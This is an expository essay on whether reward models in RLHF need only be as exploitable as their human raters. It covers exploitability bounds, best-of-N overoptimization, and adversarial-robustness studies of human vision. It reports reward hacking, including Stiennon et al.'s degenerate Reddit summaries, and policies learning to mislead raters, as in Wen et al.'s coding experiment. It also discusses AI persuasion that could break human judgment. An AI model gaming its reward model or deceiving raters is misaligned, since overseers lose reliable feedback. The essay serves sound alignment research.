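# Whether a reward model can be no more exploitable than the human raters it imitates

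## Reward models, raters and what it means to exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how human raters would score an AI system's output. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models toward behavior that people recognize as good but cannot easily write down as a rule. The reward model stands in for the raters because asking people to score every output during training would cost too much. Training then pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so a bad output that scores well can become common.

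Some people who work on AI safety respond to this worry by arguing that a reward model only has to be as hard to fool as the raters it imitates, because raters make mistakes too and developers already accept their judgment as the standard. This argument needs careful checking, because a reward model can be as hard to fool as its raters in one sense but not in another.

### How RLHF works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human ratings of its outputs and fit a reward model to those ratings. Then the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy.

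Raters usually compare outputs instead of grading them one at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a current source. The rater's preference for the second answer is one data point.

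To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. They then adjust the network until its numbers account for the raters' choices under a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Here r(x) is the score of output x. When two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any prediction.

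In the last step, the learning algorithm raises the policy's average score. The usual objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting behavior. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Most of the examples below use best-of-N because it makes the arithmetic of exploitation easy to follow.

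OpenAI's InstructGPT established this three-stage recipe in 2022. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the answer, so nothing has to imitate a rater. They still use reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, for which no such checker exists.

### Three scores for one output

Take a single prompt and a possible output x. Three numbers describe it:

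- V(x) is its true quality, by the standard the developers care about.
- H(x) is the typical rater's judgment of it, meaning the average over many raters working under normal conditions.
- R(x) is the reward model's score.

Averaging removes a rater's random slips from H but leaves in the mistakes that most raters share.

An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, illustrates the three scores. The policy wrote programs to solve coding problems. V was whether a program passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. H was whether students of computer science or electronic engineering, given ten minutes, judged the program correct. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so for R they used a substitute that checked only whether the program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this check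 because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests of their own.

This crude R predicted the raters fairly well. Its correlation with their judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' judgments at only 0.49, so a good imitation of the raters reproduced some of their mistakes.

An exploit is an output that an evaluator scores well above its true quality. The three scores distinguish two kinds. In the first, R overrates an output that H does not, such as gibberish that happens to score well. In the second, both overrate the output, because the reward model has learned the raters' weakness from their ratings. Wen and colleagues argue that the first kind does less harm, since people who see the output can reject it. They also expect it to be easier to find, because the policy is trained directly on R's scores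 and never on H's.

### How much true quality a search can lose

An exploit does damage only if a search finds it. Let S be the set of outputs that a particular search can reach, such as the N samples in best-of-N or everything a policy could come to produce under a given amount of training. An evaluator's exploitability for that search is the true quality of the best output in S minus the true quality of the output in S that the evaluator scores highest. Theorists call much the same quantity regret. For example, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the gap in true reward between a strong comparison policy and the policy that a search produces with an imperfect reward model.

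On this definition, an evaluator's exploitability can only be stated relative to a particular search. Raters who do well at picking the best of four answers might do badly at picking the best of a million.

Suppose now that H is never more than h away from V on any output in S. Call the truly best output b, and call the raters' top pick p. Then:

1. V(p) ≥ H(p) − h, because the raters overrate p by at most h.
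2. H(p) ≥ H(b), because p has the highest H.
3. H(b) ≥ V(b) − h, because the raters underrate b by at most h.

Chaining the three gives V(p) ≥ V(b) − 2h. Choosing by the raters' judgment loses at most 2h.

Suppose also that R differs from H by at most e on S. The two errors can add up, so R differs from V by at most h + e. The same three steps, with h + e in place of h and the reward model's top pick in place of p, show that choosing by the reward model loses at most 2h + 2e. The steps still work when training includes a KL penalty, provided the same penalty applies to every policy in the comparison.

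Suppose h is 1 point on a ten-point scale and e is half a point. The raters could give 7 to an answer worth 8 and 7.01 to an answer worth 6.01. They would then choose an answer that is 1.99 points worse. The reward model could lower the good answer's score to 6.5 and raise the score of an answer worth 5.01 to 6.51, increasing the loss to 2.99 points. The bounds are 2 and 3 points, so neither could be much tighter.

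The error e in the bound should exclude any constant difference between R and H across a prompt's answers, because raters' comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes such constants by subtracting from each score the average score for its prompt, which leaves the gap between any two answers to that prompt unchanged.

These bounds are worst cases, so although the reward model's bound is 2e higher than the raters', its actual loss may be larger or smaller than theirs. Its deviations from the raters' scores can correct their errors as well as add to them. In the example, the raters scored the better answer 7 and the worse one 7.01. A reward model that scores them 7.2 and 6.9 stays within half a point of the raters and picks the better answer. If e is at least as large as h, R could even equal V everywhere.

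### Why average accuracy does not give the bound

Both h and e are maximum errors over everything the search can reach. Developers normally measure how often the reward model agrees with raters on a held-out sample of comparisons, but e can be very large even when that agreement is high.

Suppose for now that the raters are perfect, so that H equals V, and that the quality of the policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The reward model matches the raters on 999 answers in 1,000 and gives the remaining answer, which is worthless, a score of 11. It ranks a random pair of answers the same way the raters do about 99.8% of the time, and its average error is 0.011 points. Best-of-N then gives the following results.

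| Answers sampled (N) | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1,000. Sampling more answers helps at first, because a larger sample contains better ones. A large enough sample, though, is likely to include an overrated answer too, and the search will pick it because it outscores everything else. If the reward model had instead scored one answer in 1,000 much too low, it would have done far less harm, because the search would have passed over that answer and picked another good one.

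Average accuracy still gives a weaker guarantee. The chance that best-of-N returns a particular answer is at most N times the chance that the policy writes that answer in one attempt, so the average error on the chosen answer is at most N times the average error on ordinary answers. For N = 10 that limit is 0.11 points, which is useful. For N = 1,000 it is 11 points, which rules nothing out on a ten-point scale.

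A KL penalty does not rule out this problem. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that best-of-N stays within a KL divergence of ln N − 1 + 1/N from the starting policy, which is about 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. This limit grows with the logarithm of N, while the expected number of overrated answers in the sample grows in proportion to N. A policy that wrote only overrated answers would have a KL divergence of only about 6.9 from the starting policy.

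Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the table. They fix the reward model's root-mean-square error ε, measured against true quality on the starting policy's answers. Their upper limit on the loss from best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as ε times the square root of N, because a larger sample is also more likely to include rare answers where the reward model may be badly wrong. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about that second rate. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss falls only as ε to the power two thirds, so halving the reward model's error reduces that loss by a bit over a third.

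More ratings do not necessarily help either. An earlier theoretical paper, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), studies a reward model fitted in the standard way to raters' comparisons. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted model converges to the true reward, when error is weighted by the kinds of comparison the data contain. But the paper gives a problem with four possible outputs where the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. On the same problem, a cautious variant that lowers the estimated reward of outputs the data cover poorly has a shortfall that shrinks toward zero.

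Training adds a further difficulty because it changes the answers the policy writes. The raters compared answers from the starting policy, but the reward model must later score answers that were rare or absent among those. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited ratings and training. A reward model that cannot reproduce the raters' judgments exactly will learn the best approximation for the answers it was trained on, which may not be the best one for later answers.

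### What "no more exploitable than the raters" can mean

Distinguishing V, H and R separates the claim that a reward model need only match its raters into three different claims. A toy case with four possible answers shows how these claims differ.

| Answer | True quality | Raters | Exact copy | Copy with a misplaced error | Copy with many smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
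| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Top-scored answer | A | C | C | D | B |
| True quality lost | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The strictest version requires the reward model to make the same errors as the raters. The exact copy overrates answer C just as the raters do, picks C as they would, and loses the same 4 points. Here e is zero, and every exploit of the reward model is also an exploit of the raters. A finite set of ratings can't guarantee this for answers unlike those the raters saw. This version also rules out correcting any of the raters' mistakes.

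A looser version requires the same rate of errors. Accuracy tests provide evidence about this version, as do the correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 in the programming experiment. But the copy with a misplaced error is wrong on one answer in four, as the raters are, and it loses 7 points while they lose 4. Two evaluators can make the same number of mistakes and lose very different amounts under a search, depending on how large the overratings are and whether the search can reach them.

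The remaining version requires the reward model to lose no more than the raters would under the same search. The copy with many smaller errors misjudges three answers out of four, so it fails both of the other tests, but it loses only 2 points. This version matters most for the outcome of training because it concerns the quality of what the policy ends up producing. It is also the hardest to check, because people would have to score every candidate in the search, which is the expense reward models exist to avoid, and comparing the results would require an independent measure of V.

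The words "same search" also matter. During training, a policy can collect as many scores from a reward model as its developers are willing to compute, while a human rater normally sees a few outputs that nobody has tuned against that rater. Raters may seem hard to fool partly because nothing has searched as thoroughly for outputs that fool them.

The question is whether a policy trained against the reward model loses more true quality than it would if the raters scored every output themselves in the same training.

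## The case for a human standard, and how robust human judges are

Asking a reward model only to match its raters makes sense if there is a reason to treat people as the standard and if people are hard enough to fool that matching them is useful. Most of the evidence on how hard people are to fool comes from image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade fooling neural networks and have more recently tried the same methods on people.

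### Why people might be the right standard

One reason for a human standard comes from the definition of an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a network misjudges it although it still looks ordinary to people. Zack Davis points out in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that this definition depends on people. A program can search for the small change to a photograph of a bird that most increases a classifier's error, but it cannot tell whether the result is an adversarial example, because that depends on whether the photograph still looks like a bird to a person. On Davis's account, a classifier is robust if any small change that alters its answer would alter a person's answer too. A classifier that always agreed with people would then have no adversarial examples, and it would make no sense to ask it to be more robust than they are.

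Davis illustrates this with a handwritten-digit classifier that Madry and colleagues built by adversarial training. At each step they searched for small changes to the images that fooled the network, then trained it to classify the changed images correctly. When they attacked the finished network with larger changes, the changes no longer looked like random noise. The search deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and erased the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. A person would have changed their answer too, so it is hard to call the network's new answer a mistake.

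This works for digits because a mark that everyone reads as a 7 is a 7, so true quality V coincides with the raters' judgment H. The two can differ for a computer program, since every rater may accept one that crashes. If the reward model accepts it too, the program isn't an adversarial example in Davis's sense, because the model and the raters agree. The definition therefore supports a human standard for e, the reward model's departure from its raters, but does not address h, the raters' own error.

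Another argument is that perfect robustness may be out of reach for any system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research organization FAR AI, raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems cannot achieve it. Such systems might keep exploiting one another, settle into something like mutually assured destruction, or agree to modify themselves so that they no longer exploit one another. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a more general argument based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimize for it. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and training does not produce exactly what they did write down. These two shortfalls correspond roughly to h and e. Strong optimization can turn the resulting gap between intention and behavior into a serious failure.

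If no evaluator can be perfect, requiring perfection would rule out every reward model, and human performance is a natural standard to use instead. Neither FAR AI nor *Take Goodhart Seriously* adopts it. FAR AI grants that an aligned system might stay exploitable without being dangerous, especially if it can improve itself, but it puts most of its hope in fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when the machine-learning systems involved can be fooled. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on optimization in general-purpose AI. Both remedies would be just as useful if reward models were exactly as exploitable as their raters.

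The most intuitive argument is that people already rely on judges who can be fooled. Juries convict innocent people and reviewers pass flawed papers, yet courts and journals do useful work. Some writers on AI safety argue similarly that individuals' values guide them tolerably well without being robust to every possible input, so perhaps an AI system's values need not be either. On this view, people manage because they don't go looking for the inputs that would mislead them most. Someone who knows that casinos cloud their judgment can stay out of them. Similarly, a chatbot can serve ordinary users well despite having many known prompts that make it misbehave, because it doesn't seek out those prompts.

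Reward models don't meet that condition, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever they overrate. In a thought experiment from the same discussion, a genie gives you a 30,000-word book that it has optimized to convince you that the book solves the AI alignment problem. Even if you are an excellent judge of ordinary books, your opinion of this one would be almost no evidence that it does. Courts also have protections besides the good sense of jurors. An opposing lawyer attacks weak evidence, appeals correct some errors, and nobody gets to try a case ten thousand times and keep the most favorable verdict, which is roughly what best-of-N does with a reward model.

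None of these writers asserts the full position that a reward model is good enough once it is as hard to fool as its raters. Davis warns that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs is unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. Arguments that come closer to the full position also assume that, during training, raters keep scoring the policy's latest outputs and so keep correcting the reward model.

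A speaker in the discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* proposes a different standard, that a reward model must be approximately correct everywhere. The speaker allows larger errors where both the reward model and the true values give a very low score, since a search will rarely end up there. This standard compares the reward model with V rather than with the raters, so a reward model that copied careless raters perfectly would meet the human standard but fail this one.

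Even the human standard may be hard to reach. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of making many small adjustments to a network, would keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which the learned function departs from what its trainers meant. He did not expect more computing power to remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably succeed.

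A toy experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis also describes, shows how random testing can miss squiggles. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but these were so rare that none appeared in the 10 million samples.

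### Altered images that fool people

Matching people would be a demanding standard if no search could fool them. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, come close to claiming this for vision. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that people won't see a crocodile in an altered photograph of bananas if no pixel value has changed by more than 1% of its range. Changes that small can make ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, label the bananas a crocodile, a baseball or a power drill. Wichmann and Geirhos think people aren't fooled because people recognize objects mainly by shape, and such small changes can't move an object's outline.

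Wichmann and Geirhos accept that people make visual mistakes. They set aside difficult photographs, ambiguous drawings and optical illusions because each depends on a particular picture, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any picture. They also describe a test that could prove them wrong, in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking straight at an altered photograph for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

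Earlier work had not met those conditions. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that image changes designed to fool neural networks also swayed people who saw each image for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. Wichmann and Geirhos object that people in that experiment were right only about 75% of the time on unaltered images, when guessing would give 50%. The choices were also between similar things, such as dog and cat, or cabbage and broccoli. A small change to an image can alter a decision that is already close to a guess. So the experiment is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, but weak evidence about how people judge images they have time to look at properly.

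Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for longer. They built on a report by Guo and colleagues (2022) that individual sites in the primate visual system were about as sensitive to small image changes as units deep inside adversarially trained networks. The networks could also predict which changes would affect the biological sites unusually strongly. A neuron's response can shift without the animal mistaking one object for another, so this did not show that monkeys or people could be fooled, but it suggested that adversarially trained networks might be good tools for testing whether they could.

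Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. The researchers measured how far an altered image was from the original by taking the square root of the summed squared changes to the 150,528 numbers that make up an image. The largest possible distance is about 388, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random alterations of up to 30 don't affect what people see.

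People barely noticed alterations of the same size when an ordinary network had optimized them, but when the network was adversarially trained, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. The targeted attack worked nearly as well on arbitrary photographs from the internet, at 55%. In follow-up experiments on the untargeted attack, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

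These results don't refute the crocodile conjecture. If no value changes by more than 0.01, the distance can be at most 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9, so an alteration of size 30 is nearly eight times the largest one the conjecture covers. Gaziv and colleagues also found that people typically needed about twice as large a change as the adversarially trained network to be equally disrupted. People's advantage in this setting was much smaller than the contrast between people and ordinary networks suggests.

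In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked how robust a network could ever become. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Classifiers are close to 100% accurate on the unaltered pictures. In the standard test, an attack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The best earlier classifier was right on only about 71% of the attacked pictures.

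The researchers adversarially trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula for the networks' error on attacked pictures:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated. The first two terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, and E is the error that remains. With training pictures of ideal quality, the formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. The best network they trained reached 73.71%, a record in 2024. They estimated that reaching the human level with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips.

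To see where the last 10% came from, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. The researchers assumed that each labeler would have been right on the other 7,371 pictures.

| | Correct on the 2,629 pictures that fooled the network | Estimated accuracy on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 0% | 73.71% |
| Average of three people | about 64% | 90.46% |
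| GPT-4 | 44% | 85.31% |

The people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, by 25% on average. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning the attack had left no recognizable picture of the labeled class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

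The predicted ceiling is strikingly close to the human estimate, but that estimate comes from only three raters on one team. It was also measured on pictures optimized to fool a network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, it does not show how people would do if attacked directly. People would presumably do worse. Their performance might fall even on attacks against networks as those networks become more like people, because alterations that fool the networks would then have to fool people too. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest this, since alterations fooled people only when they were made using a robust network.

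Calling a picture "invalid" also assumes that what people see determines what it shows. If an attack makes a picture labeled "horse" look like a dog to everyone, one can say either that the attack fooled people or that the picture is now of a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues take the second view and treat the picture as a flaw in the test. That is reasonable for small pictures, where the assumption more or less holds. It would be a poor way to treat medical answers, because removing wrong answers that every rater believed would hide the cases that matter.

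### What image studies leave open

The people in these experiments looked at one small picture at a time, sometimes for only a fraction of a second, and chose from a short list of categories. Raters in RLHF read whole answers, often compare two of them, and can reread a passage that bothers them. Results from 200-millisecond glimpses don't show whether a person with time to think would approve a bad argument or a dangerous plan.

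Extra time helps raters more when they can check the output. A rater can run a program to test it, but can't go and look at the bananas in an altered photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people may fail to identify pictures made with robust networks even when they have extra time, as one would expect if the alteration has removed the evidence. Image studies may therefore overstate how easily people are fooled by outputs they can check.

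In another respect, the studies make people look too robust. They measure robustness to changes below some size, so an attack has to stay close to the original image. A policy in RLHF has no original to stay close to. The KL penalty discourages answers that were very unlikely under the initial model, but within that limit the policy can choose the content, tone, structure and length of its answer, and can include reasons for believing it. Results about small changes to an image therefore don't carry over to RLHF.

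The missing original also makes it difficult to train a reward model the way Madry and colleagues trained their digit classifier. Adversarial training relies on a rule that anything close enough to a labeled picture has the same label, so nobody needs to label the altered copies. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no such rule exists for judgments of how good a situation is. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, can reverse its meaning. The alternative is to ask people about each new case, which the commenter thinks would be slow and costly, and worrying if people's own values can be fooled. Another commenter doubts that a category like "profitable business plan" has a smooth boundary, because a tiny change to a plan can change the outcome enormously. Davis replied that the boundary exists whether or not it is smooth, and that the problem is with the tools that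 approximate it.

Studies of language models provide more direct evidence about raters. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had ten minutes to judge each program, yet their verdicts were only loosely related to whether it was correct.

### Which people, and against what kind of attack

Human-level robustness depends on who is judging and under what conditions. Someone paid a few cents to compare two chatbot answers about a drug dose might skim them and pick the one that reads better, but the same person might spend an hour checking the dose if the drug were for their own child. A pharmacist would catch errors that this person would miss either way. A reward model is trained on the ratings its developers collected, so it learns the judgment of those raters under those conditions.

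The choice of raters affects the guarantee. Suppose that hurried raters misjudge answers by up to 2 points on a ten-point scale and careful ones by up to half a point. Choosing answers by the raters' judgment loses at most twice their largest error compared with choosing the best answer, which is 4 points with the hurried raters and 1 point with the careful ones. A perfect copy of either group would meet the human standard. Anyone who says that a reward model is as robust as people should therefore say which people, how long they had, and what they could look up.

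Even in the CIFAR-10 study, where labelers only had to say what a picture showed, Bartoldson and colleagues had to decide what counted as human recognition. They accepted a picture as valid if two of the four labelers, GPT-4 included, got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. They rejected a simpler rule, excluding only pictures that nobody got right, because people who were unsure often guessed correctly. A different rule would have changed the figure of 727 and therefore the adjusted scores.

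Robustness also depends on how well the attacker searches for alterations. Gaziv and colleagues found that alterations of the same size hardly affected people when an ordinary network designed them, but changed about 90% of the same people's answers when an adversarially trained network did. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds on how often such alterations exist, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision and may miss some.

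This makes it hard to compare people and networks fairly. An attacker with access to a network's internals can calculate which change to each pixel will raise the error fastest, but nobody can do that calculation for a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human answers vary from one showing to the next and depend on what the person has just seen, which also makes an attack by trial and error harder. A test that attacks the reward model directly, and attacks people only with the inputs produced by that attack, will make people look more robust than they are. For fairness, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second, separately trained network that the attack had not used. The factor of two comes from that comparison.

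No experiment on human vision has tested people against an attacker like the one raters would face if they scored every output a policy tries in training. If such an attacker could easily fool raters, a reward model could be as robust as they are to the same attack and still be easy to exploit. The human standard would also weaken over time, because better methods of finding people's weaknesses would make the same raters easier to fool.

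### Whether human values can be fooled

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, raises a more basic objection. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial inputs and on situations unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI system with good intentions could trigger such failures by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adjust, or offer temptations they could not resist. It could in effect search for inputs that break people's judgment while trying to find out what they want most. It might also produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

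Dai adds that deliberate manipulation has an advantage over defense because its success is easier to measure. A manipulator can check whether the target now believes or does what the manipulator wanted. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a simple measure of that. The same imbalance appears in RLHF, where ratings are easy to record and train on, but the honesty of the persuasion behind them is not.

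The comparison with machine learning also changed how Dai pictures human error. Dai came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations than that they are generally sensible and make mistakes only in rare cases. In this picture, the region has no clear edges, and people often judge badly outside it. If so, human robustness is a weak standard for any system that will put people in unfamiliar situations.

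One of several AI safety researchers who replied thought the analogy weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and often know when they are out of their depth. The researcher was certain that snap judgments would go wrong in strange situations, but less sure that careful reasoning would. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, the researcher noted, whereas neural networks fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that the confusion people feel when the two disagree protects them somewhat. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they already want to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories show that other people can get past this safeguard, and Dai doubted that it would hold against a much stronger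 optimizer.

A different reply granted that people behave badly on some inputs, but said that the remedies for bad human judgment might look nothing like those for insecure software, and that other problems might deserve more effort. Others suggested leaving the problem until AI systems could help with it. Another suggestion was to have an AI defer to an idealized person, or to people in a protected setting, rather than to people as they are. Dai replied that even idealized people may not be perfectly safe.

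One reader questioned whether the objection made sense, since it is hard to see how human values could fail to match a standard that they define. The usual answer separates what people approve in the moment (H) from what they would approve after proper reflection, which V can be. A person can therefore overrate an output by their own standards. This answer gives the human standard a meaning, but it also makes the standard something a rater can't report in ten minutes.

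Reflection may not settle the matter either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. They observe that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values and that writers on AI alignment had not discussed them. A value that evolution distorted could survive any amount of careful thought, because that thought would start from the distorted value. The error would then be part of V itself, so comparing a reward model with its raters could not reveal it, however careful the raters were.

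## Errors a reward model adds to those of its raters

A reward model can be easy to fool even when its raters are not, because fitting a network to their ratings introduces errors that the raters never made. These errors make up e, the gap between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgments. They arise because ratings are few and noisy, many scoring functions fit the same ratings, and the network starts out as a language model that already has biases.

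### Too few ratings and too many ways to fit them

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Two raters agreed on 72% of comparisons, and most pairs of summaries got only one rating. A single rater matched the researchers' own judgment 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time. Each rating therefore carries considerable random error, which the reward model has to average out across thousands of different pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1%.

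More ratings reduce this kind of error, however slowly, but they may not reduce another kind at all. Suppose raters care only about how thorough an answer is, and in every answer they see, length and thoroughness are equal when measured on the same scale. A reward model could then learn to score thoroughness, length or the average of the two.

| Answer | Thoroughness (the raters' score) | Length | Average of the two |
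|---|---|---|---|
| Short and thin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long and thorough | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded | 3 | 14 | 8.5 |

If the raters saw only the first three kinds of answer, all three scoring rules predict their choices equally well, and no number of further comparisons among such answers could distinguish the rules. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, a reward model that had learned thoroughness would still give its highest score to the answer worth 8, but one that had learned length, or the average, would give it to the padded answer, which the raters think is worth 3.

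Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a study by D'Amour and colleagues of networks that differed in their random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in training. The networks performed about equally well on familiar data but varied widely on unfamiliar data.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports the same pattern in 25 reward models. All were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but their scores differed on answers unlike their training data, and differed more when their underlying language models came from separate pretraining runs. A policy trained against one of the reward models became closely tuned to that model's preferences, and the reward models' scores for the policy's answers tended to diverge further as training went on.

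Reward models can diverge even when they share a pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze one small language model, Google's Gemma 2B, and trained ten separate scoring layers on top of it with the same preference data. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point gap between two answers means an 88% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring one, while equal scores mean an even chance. Some of this spread may come from constant offsets between the scoring layers, which don't affect how answers compare.

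In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found very specific blind spots in two reward models trained on the same ratings, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.7 billion. They tested both models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. The smaller model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice 84.6% of the time, but the larger model did so only 58.4% of the time. In another test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. The larger model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time, and the smaller one only 34.3%. The smaller model probably did worse because more than half of the project's posts came from a single forum about relationships, where people usually do want advice. Among such posts, a closing request for advice is a decent sign of a faithful summary, and the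 ratings did little to teach the smaller model when it isn't.

### What a policy does with the errors

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of training a policy hard against a flawed reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. The researchers could also use the reward model's scores to predict how often raters would choose the policy's summary, so they could plot predicted and actual preference on the same scale.

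As optimization increased, the predicted preference kept rising. The actual preference rose under light optimization but then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what raters preferred. This rise and fall is typical of overoptimization.

The horizontal axis of the curve is the KL divergence from the starting model. Penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies at distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The team's two final policies, trained against later reward models, ended up at 18.0 and 14.0. Raters liked both, and preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time even after an adjustment for length. The curve extends to a policy at a distance of 250. Best-of-N sampling reaches a distance of only 5.2 with 512 samples and would need about 10^109 samples to reach 250, so reinforcement learning can move much further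 from the starting model than best-of-N sampling can in practice.

That last policy summarized a post about wanting to learn gymnastics with text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of its other samples follow the same pattern, whatever the post was about: someone "stubbornly" does something, triple question marks follow, the situation is "negatively effecting" something, and the summary ends in profanity and a plea for help. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the post.

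Raters rejected these summaries, so the exploits worked only on the reward model, the kind that Wen and colleagues expected to be easier to find. The experiment is a limited guide to current systems because the team optimized this hard against only the earlier reward model, and a better one would presumably withstand more optimization. The problem also occurs with metrics that aren't neural networks. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

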